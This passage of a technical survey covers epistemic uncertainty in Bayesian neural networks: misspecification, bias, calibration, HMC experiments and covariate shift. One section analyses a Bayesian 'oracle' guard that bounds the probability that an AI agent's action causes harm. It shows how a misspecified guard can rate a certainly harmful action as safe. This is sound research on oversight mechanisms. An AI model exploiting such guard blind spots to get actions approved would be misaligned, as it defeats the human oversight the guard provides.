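One might expect very large networks to keep plenty of disagreement, because the data leave so many of their weights undetermined. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that undetermined weights need not have this effect. The analysis concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, where the true function needs fewer units than the model has. Suppose that a true unit has incoming weights $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$. Two units of the model can share its work in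 proportions $c$ and $1-c$:

$$\sqrt c\,b\,\psi(\sqrt c\,a^\top x)+\sqrt{1-c}\,b\,\psi(\sqrt{1-c}\,a^\top x)=b\,\psi(a^\top x),$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU. The function is the same for every $c$ between 0 and 1, and so is the total squared size of the weights. Neither the likelihood nor a Gaussian prior therefore favours any particular split. Rügamer derives the distribution of the shares when data are unlimited. With five inputs and two units sharing the work, $c$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and no further data will reduce it.

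In simulations with up to 16,384 examples, the sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution. In networks of exactly the right size, the predictions converged on the true function, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant because the units could still appear in any order. The spread of the weights is therefore a poor guide to the spread of the predictions.

Rügamer drew the simulated inputs from a Gaussian centred on the origin, so they covered every direction. The result assumes that the data determine a single function, so it does not apply to regions where the training data leave the function open. It still gives a more realistic version of the two-hypothesis example. Without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the network's output by 10. Data that determine the function near the origin therefore determine it at any distance, and the posterior will rightly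 have no uncertainty about inputs far larger than any in the training set.

### Uncertain labels and novel inputs

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that this certainty is not a flaw. Epistemic uncertainty is about the label, so it should be low wherever the data and the prior determine the label, even if the input is unfamiliar. When the posterior concentrates on $g$, its prediction at $x=1{,}000$ is correct, so a warning there would be a false alarm.

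The reply has a mathematical basis. If the true function $f$ is itself a draw from the prior, then after seeing the data its distribution is the posterior. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the posterior mean. For squared error, the regret of predicting $\bar f(x)$ is $(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\mid D\big]=\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid D].$$

The epistemic variance equals the expected regret at every input, familiar or not. For classification with the logarithmic loss, mutual information also equals the expected regret. An operator could not have a better measure of where predictions are likely to be poor.

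The condition requires both that the truth is in the model class and that the prior gives the right weight to different ways of extrapolating beyond the data. If the prior strongly favours horizontal lines and the truth is a rare exception, the variance can be far too low. For the reply to be convincing for deep networks, someone would have to show that disagreement tracks regret on unfamiliar inputs under the priors engineers actually use. Neither a high nor a low AUROC on a few collections of strange images would settle whether it does.

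Li and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about labels from novelty. They found that ImageNet photographs showing several objects produce unusually uncertain predictions, although they are ordinary members of the dataset. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The experiment used measures such as softmax confidence, which include aleatoric uncertainty. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, recommend measuring model disagreement for this reason.

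For an input with a correct label, such as a scan from a new hospital, tracking regret may be all that an operator needs. It doesn't help when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. No available label is right, and D'Angelo and Henning note that the true distribution of labels exists only for inputs that the original process can generate. Regret therefore has no meaning for the aeroplane, and detecting such an image requires information about the inputs themselves. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) proposes placing the prior on the distribution of the data instead of the weights, because a weight prior cannot distinguish regions full of data from empty ones. But when Li and colleagues fitted density models to ImageNet features, the models that described familiar images better were worse at detecting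 unfamiliar ones. They also found that adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar test images resembled the examples used to train it.

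## What an exact posterior says when the model class is wrong

Epistemic variance equals expected regret only if the truth belongs to the model class. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose that an engineer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The true relation is $y=x^2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 1,000 training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The engineer knows the noise level and gives the intercept and slope a flat prior. The exact posterior for the height of the line at $x$ is then close to a Gaussian with

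$$\text{mean}= x-\tfrac16,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=0.1\,\sqrt{\frac{1+12\,(x-\frac12)^2}{n}} .$$

At $x=3$ the posterior predicts 2.83, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The true value is 9, so the error is more than 220 posterior standard deviations. With 100,000 points the standard deviation falls to 0.0028 and the mean stays at 2.83. Inside the training range the error is smaller but can still be many standard deviations. At $x=0$ the line is 0.17 too low, and its standard deviation with 1,000 points is only 0.006.

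The posterior is exact here and the flat prior favours no line over another, so the overconfidence comes entirely from the assumption that the relation is linear.

### Convergence on the least bad model

Bayes' rule only compares members of the model class with one another. On average, each new example shifts the log odds between two members by the difference in their KL divergences from the truth. With Gaussian noise of known size, a line's divergence is its average squared distance from the true curve divided by twice the noise variance. A line 0.01 above the best one has a divergence 0.005 larger, so the expected log odds against it are 5 after 1,000 examples and 50 after 10,000, even though both lines fit the true curve badly.

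Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set that may have several members, though it need not converge within that set. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model class allows only a heads probability of 0.4 or 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. After 10,000 flips the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of about $e^{40}$ in favour of one of the two values. The posterior then puts almost all its probability on one wrong value, and later flips can shift almost all of it to the other.

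*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, for smooth models with finitely many parameters and a single best setting, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around that setting, but this Gaussian may have the wrong width. In one of its examples, the model assumes a variance of 1 for normal data with a different variance. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% posterior interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time. In the straight-line example, the fitted prediction at $x=3$ would have a standard deviation of 0.038 across datasets of 1,000 points, while the posterior's standard deviation is 0.028. Correcting this width would help little, because the interval would still be centred on 2.83.

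Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result on concentration near the closest member to models with infinitely many parameters. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that variational approximations centre on the same point. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, removed the usual smoothness conditions for models with a concave log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is concave for a softmax layer on fixed features but not for a whole network.

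However, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the standard condition, that the prior has weight near the closest member of the model class, is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there. A neural network's weights need not converge either, as in Rügamer's analysis of units that share a computation, but its predictions on familiar inputs still converge if all the best weight settings give the same predictions on those inputs.

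Some misspecification does little harm to the predicted mean. The 2006 paper shows that a model with a suitable prior over regression functions still recovers the right function even when its assumption of Gaussian noise is wrong. An operator needs to know which part of the model is wrong and whether the predictions depend on it.

### Bias that looks like noise

A model usually has to estimate the noise level, and that estimate can include the model's own misfit. In the example, the average squared gap between the curve and the best line is about 0.0056. If the engineer did not know the noise variance, the estimate would converge on 0.0156 instead of the true 0.01. The aleatoric estimate would be 56% too high, and the epistemic variance would still shrink towards zero.

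Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this problem affects every method that measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of predictions. Their argument starts from the standard decomposition of a predictor's expected squared error at an input:

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\mathbb E\hat f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

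Here $f$ is the true function, and the averages are over possible training sets and random starting weights. Bias and variance both come from ignorance of $f$, but the spread of predictions reflects at most the variance. A network that also learns to predict the noise variance will include its own squared error in that estimate.

Bias can occur even if the model class contains the truth, because a prior or weight decay pulls the fit away from the data. Suppose a model has one weight with a standard Gaussian prior and is fitted to four measurements of that weight, each with a noise variance of 1. The posterior variance is 0.2, and the posterior mean is on average 0.8 times the true weight. If the true weight is 3, the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance of the posterior mean across datasets is 0.16, so the expected squared error is 0.52, or 2.6 times the posterior variance.

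The same example shows that the argument is too strong for exact Bayesian inference. Averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, the squared bias is 0.04. Adding 0.16 gives 0.2, which matches the posterior variance, as it must because posterior variance equals expected regret. The posterior variance therefore includes the squared bias expected under the prior. For a deep ensemble, no such equality holds in general.

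Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods on a function of one variable. The function oscillates more than seven times between 0 and 0.4, where there is little noise, and is smooth to the right, where there is more noise. They trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, as a reference for the variance. In the oscillating region, the deep ensemble missed the true function and overestimated the noise, and its members' predictions differed little. The table gives averages over the test inputs for training sets of 100 and 500 examples.

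| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (fresh datasets) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
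| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

With 500 examples, the ensemble's variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is less than its bias of 0.10. This supports the main argument. The further claim that the methods systematically underestimate the variance does not fit the results for HMC and Laplace, whose variances are about 30 times too high or more. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high values from richer posteriors to a failure to learn the function from few examples. The HMC networks also estimated about four times as much noise as the reference, so either the sampling or the prior was probably poor, and the table is weak evidence about an exact posterior with a sensible prior.

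They advise practitioners to measure bias separately on held-out data, which is sound. They also recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, but in these results that would have been wrong for HMC and Laplace.

### What epistemic calibration can establish

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a more optimistic result, meant to complement this criticism. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs for which its sampled networks give the same distribution of probabilities, the frequency of the positive class equals the mean of that distribution. For such a model, the variance of the sampled probabilities equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

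Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose every sampled network outputs 0.7 for one group of inputs, while for a second group of equal size half the networks output 0.5 and half output 0.9. The mean is 0.7 for both groups. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second are positive, pooling the groups shows perfect calibration, but the model is not epistemically calibrated. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the networks' outputs carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

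Bias remains a problem under this definition, which compares predictions with the frequency in a group rather than the true probability at each input. For example, suppose half of the inputs are certainly positive and half certainly negative, and all of a model's sampled networks output 0.5 for every input. The model is epistemically calibrated and its epistemic uncertainty is zero, but it has learned nothing that distinguishes the inputs. Jiménez and colleagues would count its entire error as bias.

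In Hoarau's experiments, calibration depended on whether the model suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on two Gaussian clusters for which a linear boundary is optimal. On features from CIFAR-10 images, it did worse than Monte Carlo dropout and was the second worst of the methods that met the theory's assumptions. Hoarau's test can detect some failures on familiar data, but it needs labels for many inputs with similar predictions, so it cannot show that a model is calibrated on a kind of input that nobody has labeled.

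### How far flexible networks avoid the problem

Defenders of Bayesian deep learning can reply that nobody uses straight lines for hard problems. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the error due to the model class then vanishes, so they put more weight on the bias from finite data and regularisation.

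The reply is largely right inside the training range. If the engineer replaces the line with a higher-degree polynomial, again with a flat prior, the systematic error disappears and the standard deviation at $x=0.5$ stays small. The table gives exact large-sample values for 1,000 points.

| Model | Systematic error at 0.5 | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Systematic error at 3 | Standard deviation at 3 |
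|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.083 | 0.003 | 6.17 | 0.028 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Quartic | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 25 |

At $x=3$ the richer classes also become far less certain, as an operator would want. But a polynomial example makes the reply look stronger than it is, because these classes contain $x^2$ everywhere, not just between 0 and 1. The approximation theorem for networks applies only within the bounded region.

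A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. Ten pieces of equal width that join points on the curve $x^2$ stay within 0.0025 of it between 0 and 1, where the data are. If the last piece continues past 1, the prediction at $x=3$ is 4.8, while the true value is 9. As the number of pieces grows, the error between 0 and 1 goes to zero, but the prediction at $x=3$ rises only to 5, which is still off by 4. Whether the posterior is uncertain there depends on how much weight the prior gives to functions that bend again between 1 and 3. Making the network more flexible therefore replaces the problem of a wrong model class with the problem of choosing a prior over functions.

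The boundary between inside and outside the training distribution is gradual. In a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, Young draws a small fraction of the training inputs from the region where the labels depend on the hidden bit. Most of the uncertainty remains until the number of examples is comparable to one divided by that fraction. If one input in 100,000 comes from this region, a training set of 10,000 will probably contain none, even though the region is part of the training distribution.

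Young also shows that an ensemble's members can come to agree through good training while the quantity they predict remains uncertain. This can happen when systems train on many datasets and learn to make the ideal Bayesian prediction for a new one. If every member learns this prediction perfectly, they all give the hidden bit a probability of one half, so their disagreement is zero even though the bit is still unknown. In Young's experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the mutual information stayed constant. A more flexible network would not have helped, because the model class already contained the right predictor.

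### Selecting a model and combining models

A combination of several models may be right even if every model in the class is wrong. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explains why Bayesian model averaging is not a method for finding such a combination. It assumes that exactly one model generated all the data, and its weights represent uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, that uncertainty disappears and the average reduces to a single model.

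Minka's illustration has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the positive class if it lies inside at least two of them, but under each of the three hypotheses, the positive class is the inside of a single circle. An equally weighted vote among the hypotheses classifies every point correctly. The Bayesian average starts near this vote and gets worse with more data, because it shifts its weight to the circle with the lowest error. With enough data, this happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%. Minka's remedy is to keep Bayes' rule but make each hypothesis a weighted combination of circles.

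Comparisons between Bayesian networks and deep ensembles are hard to interpret because an ensemble weights its members equally however much data there is. It may therefore predict better because it combines models rather than because it is closer to the posterior. For regression, this advantage should shrink in large networks, since a single network of twice the width can compute the average of two networks, so the wider model class already includes the combination.

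Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, expresses the same problem in terms of losses. Bayesian inference controls the average loss of the individual models, but predictive performance depends on the loss of their averaged prediction, which is never larger, by Jensen's inequality. In the coin example, each of the two models has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.714, while an equal mixture predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693, the lowest possible. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this difference, so the posterior can concentrate on one of the two models.

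Masegosa derives a tighter bound on the loss of the average:

$$\text{loss of the average}\;\le\;\text{average loss}-\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\,p(y\mid x,w)}{2\max_w p(y\mid x,w)^2}\right].$$

The last term lowers the bound when the models' predictions differ. For the equal mixture of coins it is 0.014, which lowers the bound from 0.714 to 0.700. Minimising an estimate of this bound from the training data, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, gives a new distribution over the weights. This distribution can replace the posterior in variational inference or ensemble training.

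In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted linear models that assume equal noise everywhere to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models instead of settling on the best one. Their SafeBayes method raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that a power of 0.1 makes 1,000 examples count as 100. The method chooses this power, called the learning rate, from the data.

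SafeBayes restores concentration on the best single model, but Masegosa argues that this concentration causes poor predictions. In the straight-line example, a power of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation at $x=3$ from 0.028 to 0.087 and leave the prediction at 2.83. This adjustment widens the posterior, whereas a cold posterior is narrower than the standard one. Even so, some researchers also attribute the benefits of cold posteriors in image classification to a misspecified likelihood.

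### Posteriors that aim at prediction

The predictively oriented posterior, introduced by McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, scores the average prediction directly. The exact Bayesian posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises the first expression below, which is the negative ELBO without any restriction on $q$. The new posterior minimises the second, in its simplest form:

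$$-\sum_i \mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad -\sum_i \log \mathbb E_{q}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The only change is the order of the logarithm and the average. If the class contains the truth, both posteriors concentrate on it. If some mixture of members predicts better than any single one, the new posterior converges on the best mixture and stays spread out no matter how much data arrives. In a regression example from McLatchie and colleagues, the coefficient is $+2$ for a random half of the observations and $-2$ for the other half. Least squares would estimate a coefficient of 0, which describes none of the data, while the new posterior keeps weight on both values.

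They prove that its predictions become calibrated if some mixture of the models reproduces the truth exactly. Otherwise a gap remains. The theorems concern new data from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover unfamiliar inputs. In the straight-line example, the lines tangent to the curve between 0 and 1 predict values from 0 to 5 at $x=3$. A mixture of them would show more disagreement than the Bayesian posterior and so give a better warning, but its predictions would still miss the true value of 9.

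The disagreement also means something different. With the fair coin, the new posterior keeps half of its weight on 0.4 and half on 0.6 forever. Its members still disagree, but its prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, so its regret is zero. The Bayesian posterior has no disagreement but a positive regret. Masegosa's main illustration is similar. If a linear model assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the real value is 2, the improved posterior compensates by spreading out the intercept, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. That spread represents noise in the outcome, so someone who reads it as epistemic uncertainty would wrongly expect more data to reduce it.

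Computation has limited the method so far. The formula for the new posterior's density contains the posterior itself, so standard samplers cannot use it. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) replaces one set of parameters with $m$ sets and averages their predictions. The joint density of these sets is known up to a constant, so ordinary samplers such as HMC can use it. The approximation error falls in proportion to $1/m$. The paper's applications come from epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics. For a network with a million weights, 20 sets would require sampling in 20 million dimensions.

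### Checking the model against data

An engineer can leave the posterior unchanged and test whether the model fits. In a posterior predictive check, the engineer repeatedly draws parameters from the posterior and uses each draw to simulate a new set of labels for the training inputs. The engineer then compares some summary of the simulated data with the same summary of the real data. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model is missing something.

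Whether the check detects the misfit depends on the summary chosen. In the straight-line example, the average signed distance of the labels from the fitted line can't detect it, because least squares always makes that average zero. The average over inputs below 0.1 can. The roughly 100 points there lie 0.12 above the line on average, while the same average varies by only about 0.012 across simulations. The overall scatter around the line also detects the misfit if the engineer has fixed the noise at its true value of 0.1. If the model has estimated the noise, its estimate already includes the excess scatter, so the check passes.

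No summary can reveal a misfit that isn't present in the data. Suppose the truth is $y=x$ up to $x=1$ and $y=x^2$ beyond. The straight line is then exactly right throughout the training range, so it fails checks only by chance. At $x=3$ it predicts about 3 with a standard deviation of 0.028, but the true value is again 9. A few labelled examples near $x=3$ would expose the error. For a medical classifier, the equivalent is a set of labelled scans from the new hospital, since a larger test set from the old one would not show how the classifier performs at the new one.

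### A safety guarantee that depends on the true theory

Some proposals for AI safety rely on a posterior to decide what a system may do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guard that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm. The most probable theory of the world may be wrong, so they derive an upper bound that takes less probable theories into account. Let $P(i)$ be the prior probability of theory $i$, $P(i\mid Z)$ its posterior probability after the observations $Z$, and $h_i$ the probability of harm according to that theory. If $i^*$ is the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times,

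$$h_{i^*}\;\le\;\sup_i\;\frac{P(i\mid Z)\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

The proof tracks $1/P(i^*\mid Z)$, which does not rise on average when the observations come from $i^*$. By a standard inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The bound follows because the true theory is among those on the right-hand side.

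The bound can be very conservative. If $\delta=0.05$ and the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, dividing by the denominator multiplies the numerator by 20 million. Certifying a risk below 1% then requires $P(i\mid Z)\,h_i$ to be below $5\times10^{-10}$ for every theory. A theory that predicts certain harm and fits the observations as well as the true one would block the action indefinitely. That is reasonable when the data do not settle which theory is true, as in Young's example.

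All of this requires $P(i^*)$ to be positive. Suppose the guard's hypotheses are only straight lines, on a fine grid, and harm means a value above 5 at $x=3$. After 1,000 observations, a line that reaches 5 there has a posterior probability about $e^{3000}$ times smaller than the best line's. The guard's estimate of the risk is therefore practically zero, although harm is certain.

One way to satisfy the assumption that the model class contains the truth is to include every theory that a computer program can express. A common prior halves a theory's weight for each additional bit of program length, so a 100-bit theory starts with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Evidence that distinguishes the theories can overcome this factor quickly, because wrong theories lose weight exponentially. But evidence can't remove rivals that agree with the truth on everything observed so far. Nobody can compute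 the posterior over all programs exactly, either.

We can also relax the assumption to require only a theory that is nearly right. If the best available theory has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the truth per observation, then by the same argument its posterior probability stays above roughly $\delta P(i)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}$ after $t$ observations. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee weakens by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 observations. The guarantee also bounds only the harm that this theory predicts, and a theory can fit past observations closely but be wrong about a harmful event that has never occurred. A predictively oriented posterior would replace the true theory with a mixture that predicts correctly, but its guarantees are about average performance on familiar data, while a guard has to judge rare and unfamiliar actions.

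## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments on full-sized networks

Nobody can compute the posterior of a real image classifier exactly, and the closest substitute is a very long run of HMC. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports such runs on 512 TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. The researchers wanted a reference for how Bayesian networks behave when the approximation to the posterior is as accurate as possible, and did not offer HMC as a practical method.

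### Seventy thousand steps per sample

Their main network was a residual network with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 weights. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a number that divides evenly among the chips. They replaced batch normalisation, a common component, because it makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, which makes the likelihood hard to interpret. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, because a loss averaged over altered copies does not correspond to a proper likelihood.

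They chose the length of each simulated path by reasoning from the prior. If the posterior equaled the prior, each weight would swing back and forth like a mass on a spring. After a quarter of a swing, its position would depend only on the random kick, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. With a prior standard deviation of $s$, a quarter swing takes a time of $\pi s/2$, which is 0.70 for their prior variance of 1/5. At a step size of 0.00001, this comes to 70,248 leapfrog steps, each with a gradient over the full training set. Larger steps would have required fewer gradients, but making the steps ten times larger cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

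The experiment used three chains, which are separate runs of the sampler from different random starts. The first 50 samples from each chain were discarded and the next 240 were kept. The three chains together took about 61 million passes over the training data. Ordinary training in the same study took 500 passes, so the same amount of computation could have trained about 120,000 networks.

### Whether the chains converged

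Chains that have each explored the whole posterior should look alike. A standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within a single chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range and larger if each is stuck in its own region. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues computed it for every weight and every class probability on the test images.

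Most weights had a low $\hat R$, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. Part of this difference is harmless, because two networks can have the same units in a different order, which changes the weights but not the predictions. The chains' predictions, which matter more, agreed much better. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% for a text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly over the first samples and levelled off after about 50.

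These checks can reveal a failure to converge but can't prove convergence. Three chains that all miss the same region will agree, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered region could contain most of the posterior's probability. The $\hat R$ values also come from ordinary test images. One chain's predicted class matched that of the other two combined on 94% of those images, but on only 86% of corrupted images. Some of this drop is expected, because small differences between chains change the predicted class more often when the class probabilities are close. Even so, the runs are a less precise guide to the exact posterior on unfamiliar inputs, where a guide is most needed.

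### Better on ordinary images, worse on corrupted ones

On ordinary test data for all three classification tasks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews), HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than every other method, including an ensemble of 50 networks. This is evidence against the suspicion that Bayesian networks predict poorly because the posterior itself is bad.

They then tried two kinds of unusual input. For the first, they used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from images of other things.

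| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.881 | 0.857 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN, a specialised detector | 0.967 | 0.858 |
| Mahalanobis, a specialised detector | 0.991 | 0.882 |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Given a random house number and a random CIFAR-10 image, it ranks the two wrongly about 1% of the time. HMC and the ensemble, scored by softmax confidence, do so 12% and 15% of the time. Nearly exact inference was thus slightly better than the ensemble but much worse than a method designed to detect unfamiliar images. Because softmax confidence also includes aleatoric uncertainty, this comparison is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than it seems. Mutual information might have done better or worse.

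The second kind of unusual input was a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 16 types of damage such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. The correct labels stay the same, so this is covariate shift. The table gives accuracy on both sets and the share of images for which each method chose the same class as HMC. The figures for HMC itself come from comparing one chain with the other two.

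| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, ordinary | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
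| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |

HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the corrupted images. It lost its six-point lead over a single ordinary network, which was clearly better at high corruption intensities. SGLD, which is meant to approximate HMC but takes small-batch steps and never corrects its errors, was almost eight points more accurate than HMC.

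The table also bears on whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. On ordinary images, the ensemble matched HMC's predictions as often as SGLD did, and more often than mean-field inference. On corrupted images, every method's predictions differed from HMC's on at least 19% of the images, and the differences mostly helped. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues conclude that an approximate Bayesian method that does well on corrupted data may do so because it approximates the posterior badly.

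### Always-black pixels

Izmailov and Wilson, with different co-authors, investigated why HMC did worse than the MAP estimate on some corrupted images in the first study (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*). The most striking case was the most heavily pixelated photographs, which people can still recognise. HMC's accuracy on these was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate, although HMC had been more than five points better on ordinary images.

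Their explanation is easiest to follow with handwritten digits. The pixels near the border are black, or zero, in every training image. Let $w$ be the weight that connects one such pixel to a unit in the first hidden layer, and let $W'$ be all the other weights.

1. The network multiplies $w$ by the pixel's value. That value is zero in every training image, so $w$ has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood depends only on $W'$.
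2. The usual prior treats the weights as independent, so it is the product $p(W')\,p(w)$. Bayes' rule then gives
$$p(W', w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W')\,p(W')}{p(D)}\;p(w).$$
The posterior of $w$ is therefore exactly its prior, however many images the network has seen.
3. The MAP estimate maximises the two factors separately. It sets $w$ to the peak of its Gaussian prior, which is zero, and so ignores the pixel for good.
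4. If damage to an image lights up the pixel, every network drawn from the posterior multiplies the new value by a random number and passes the result on to the next layer.

The noise can be large. In the digit experiments, each weight had a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If 100 border pixels rise to 1, each hidden unit receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$.

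Averaging over many networks cancels this noise in a linear model, because the random inputs average to zero. A ReLU prevents the cancellation by setting negative inputs to 0. A unit whose input is 0 outputs 0 in the MAP network, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises its average output to 0.40. The later layers then receive patterns that never occurred in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also prove that if the other weights are bounded and the pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's predicted class normally depends only on its random weights, not on the rest of the image.

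### From black pixels to any fixed pattern

Photographs rarely have pixels that are always black, but the argument also applies to any linear combination of input features that is constant across the training data. A Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, so rotating the axes to make this combination a single coordinate lets the same proof apply. The earlier regression example, with $x_1=x_2$ in all the training data, is one such case, and the posterior variance in the direction perpendicular to the data keeps its prior value of 1.

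A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so constant patterns matter only if they occur within the small patches of the images. A black border does no harm by itself. Shifting an image sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged, and Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on shifted digits. Random noise disturbs the patches in every direction, including directions in which they hardly vary in training, and it was among the most harmful corruptions.

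Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this mechanism. In directions where the digit images barely vary, the weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images only along the 50 directions with the least variation, HMC's accuracy fell but the MAP network's barely changed. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust. The theory also predicts that HMC will do poorly with very small training sets, because many directions are constant by chance across so few images. With 50 training digits, HMC classified 53% of test images correctly and the MAP estimate 66%. With 1,000 digits, both reached 90%.

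The same reasoning explains why cruder methods are less affected. A deep ensemble averages several networks that are each close to a MAP estimate. In the regression example, mean-field inference gives the unconstrained direction a variance of 1/11 instead of 1, so it adds far less noise. On digits with Gaussian noise, a fully connected network reached 71% accuracy with the MAP estimate, 63% with mean-field inference and 43% with HMC. Mean-field inference can still have the same fault as HMC when the constant pattern is a single black pixel, because its approximate posterior for the corresponding weight can then match the prior exactly.

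### Two repaired priors

If the damage comes from weights that keep a wide prior, one remedy is to narrow the prior where the data have nothing to say. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues do this with a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first layer's weights the distribution

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. If the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$ along some principal direction, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$ in that direction. Where the inputs never vary, only $\epsilon$ is left. For a convolutional network, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

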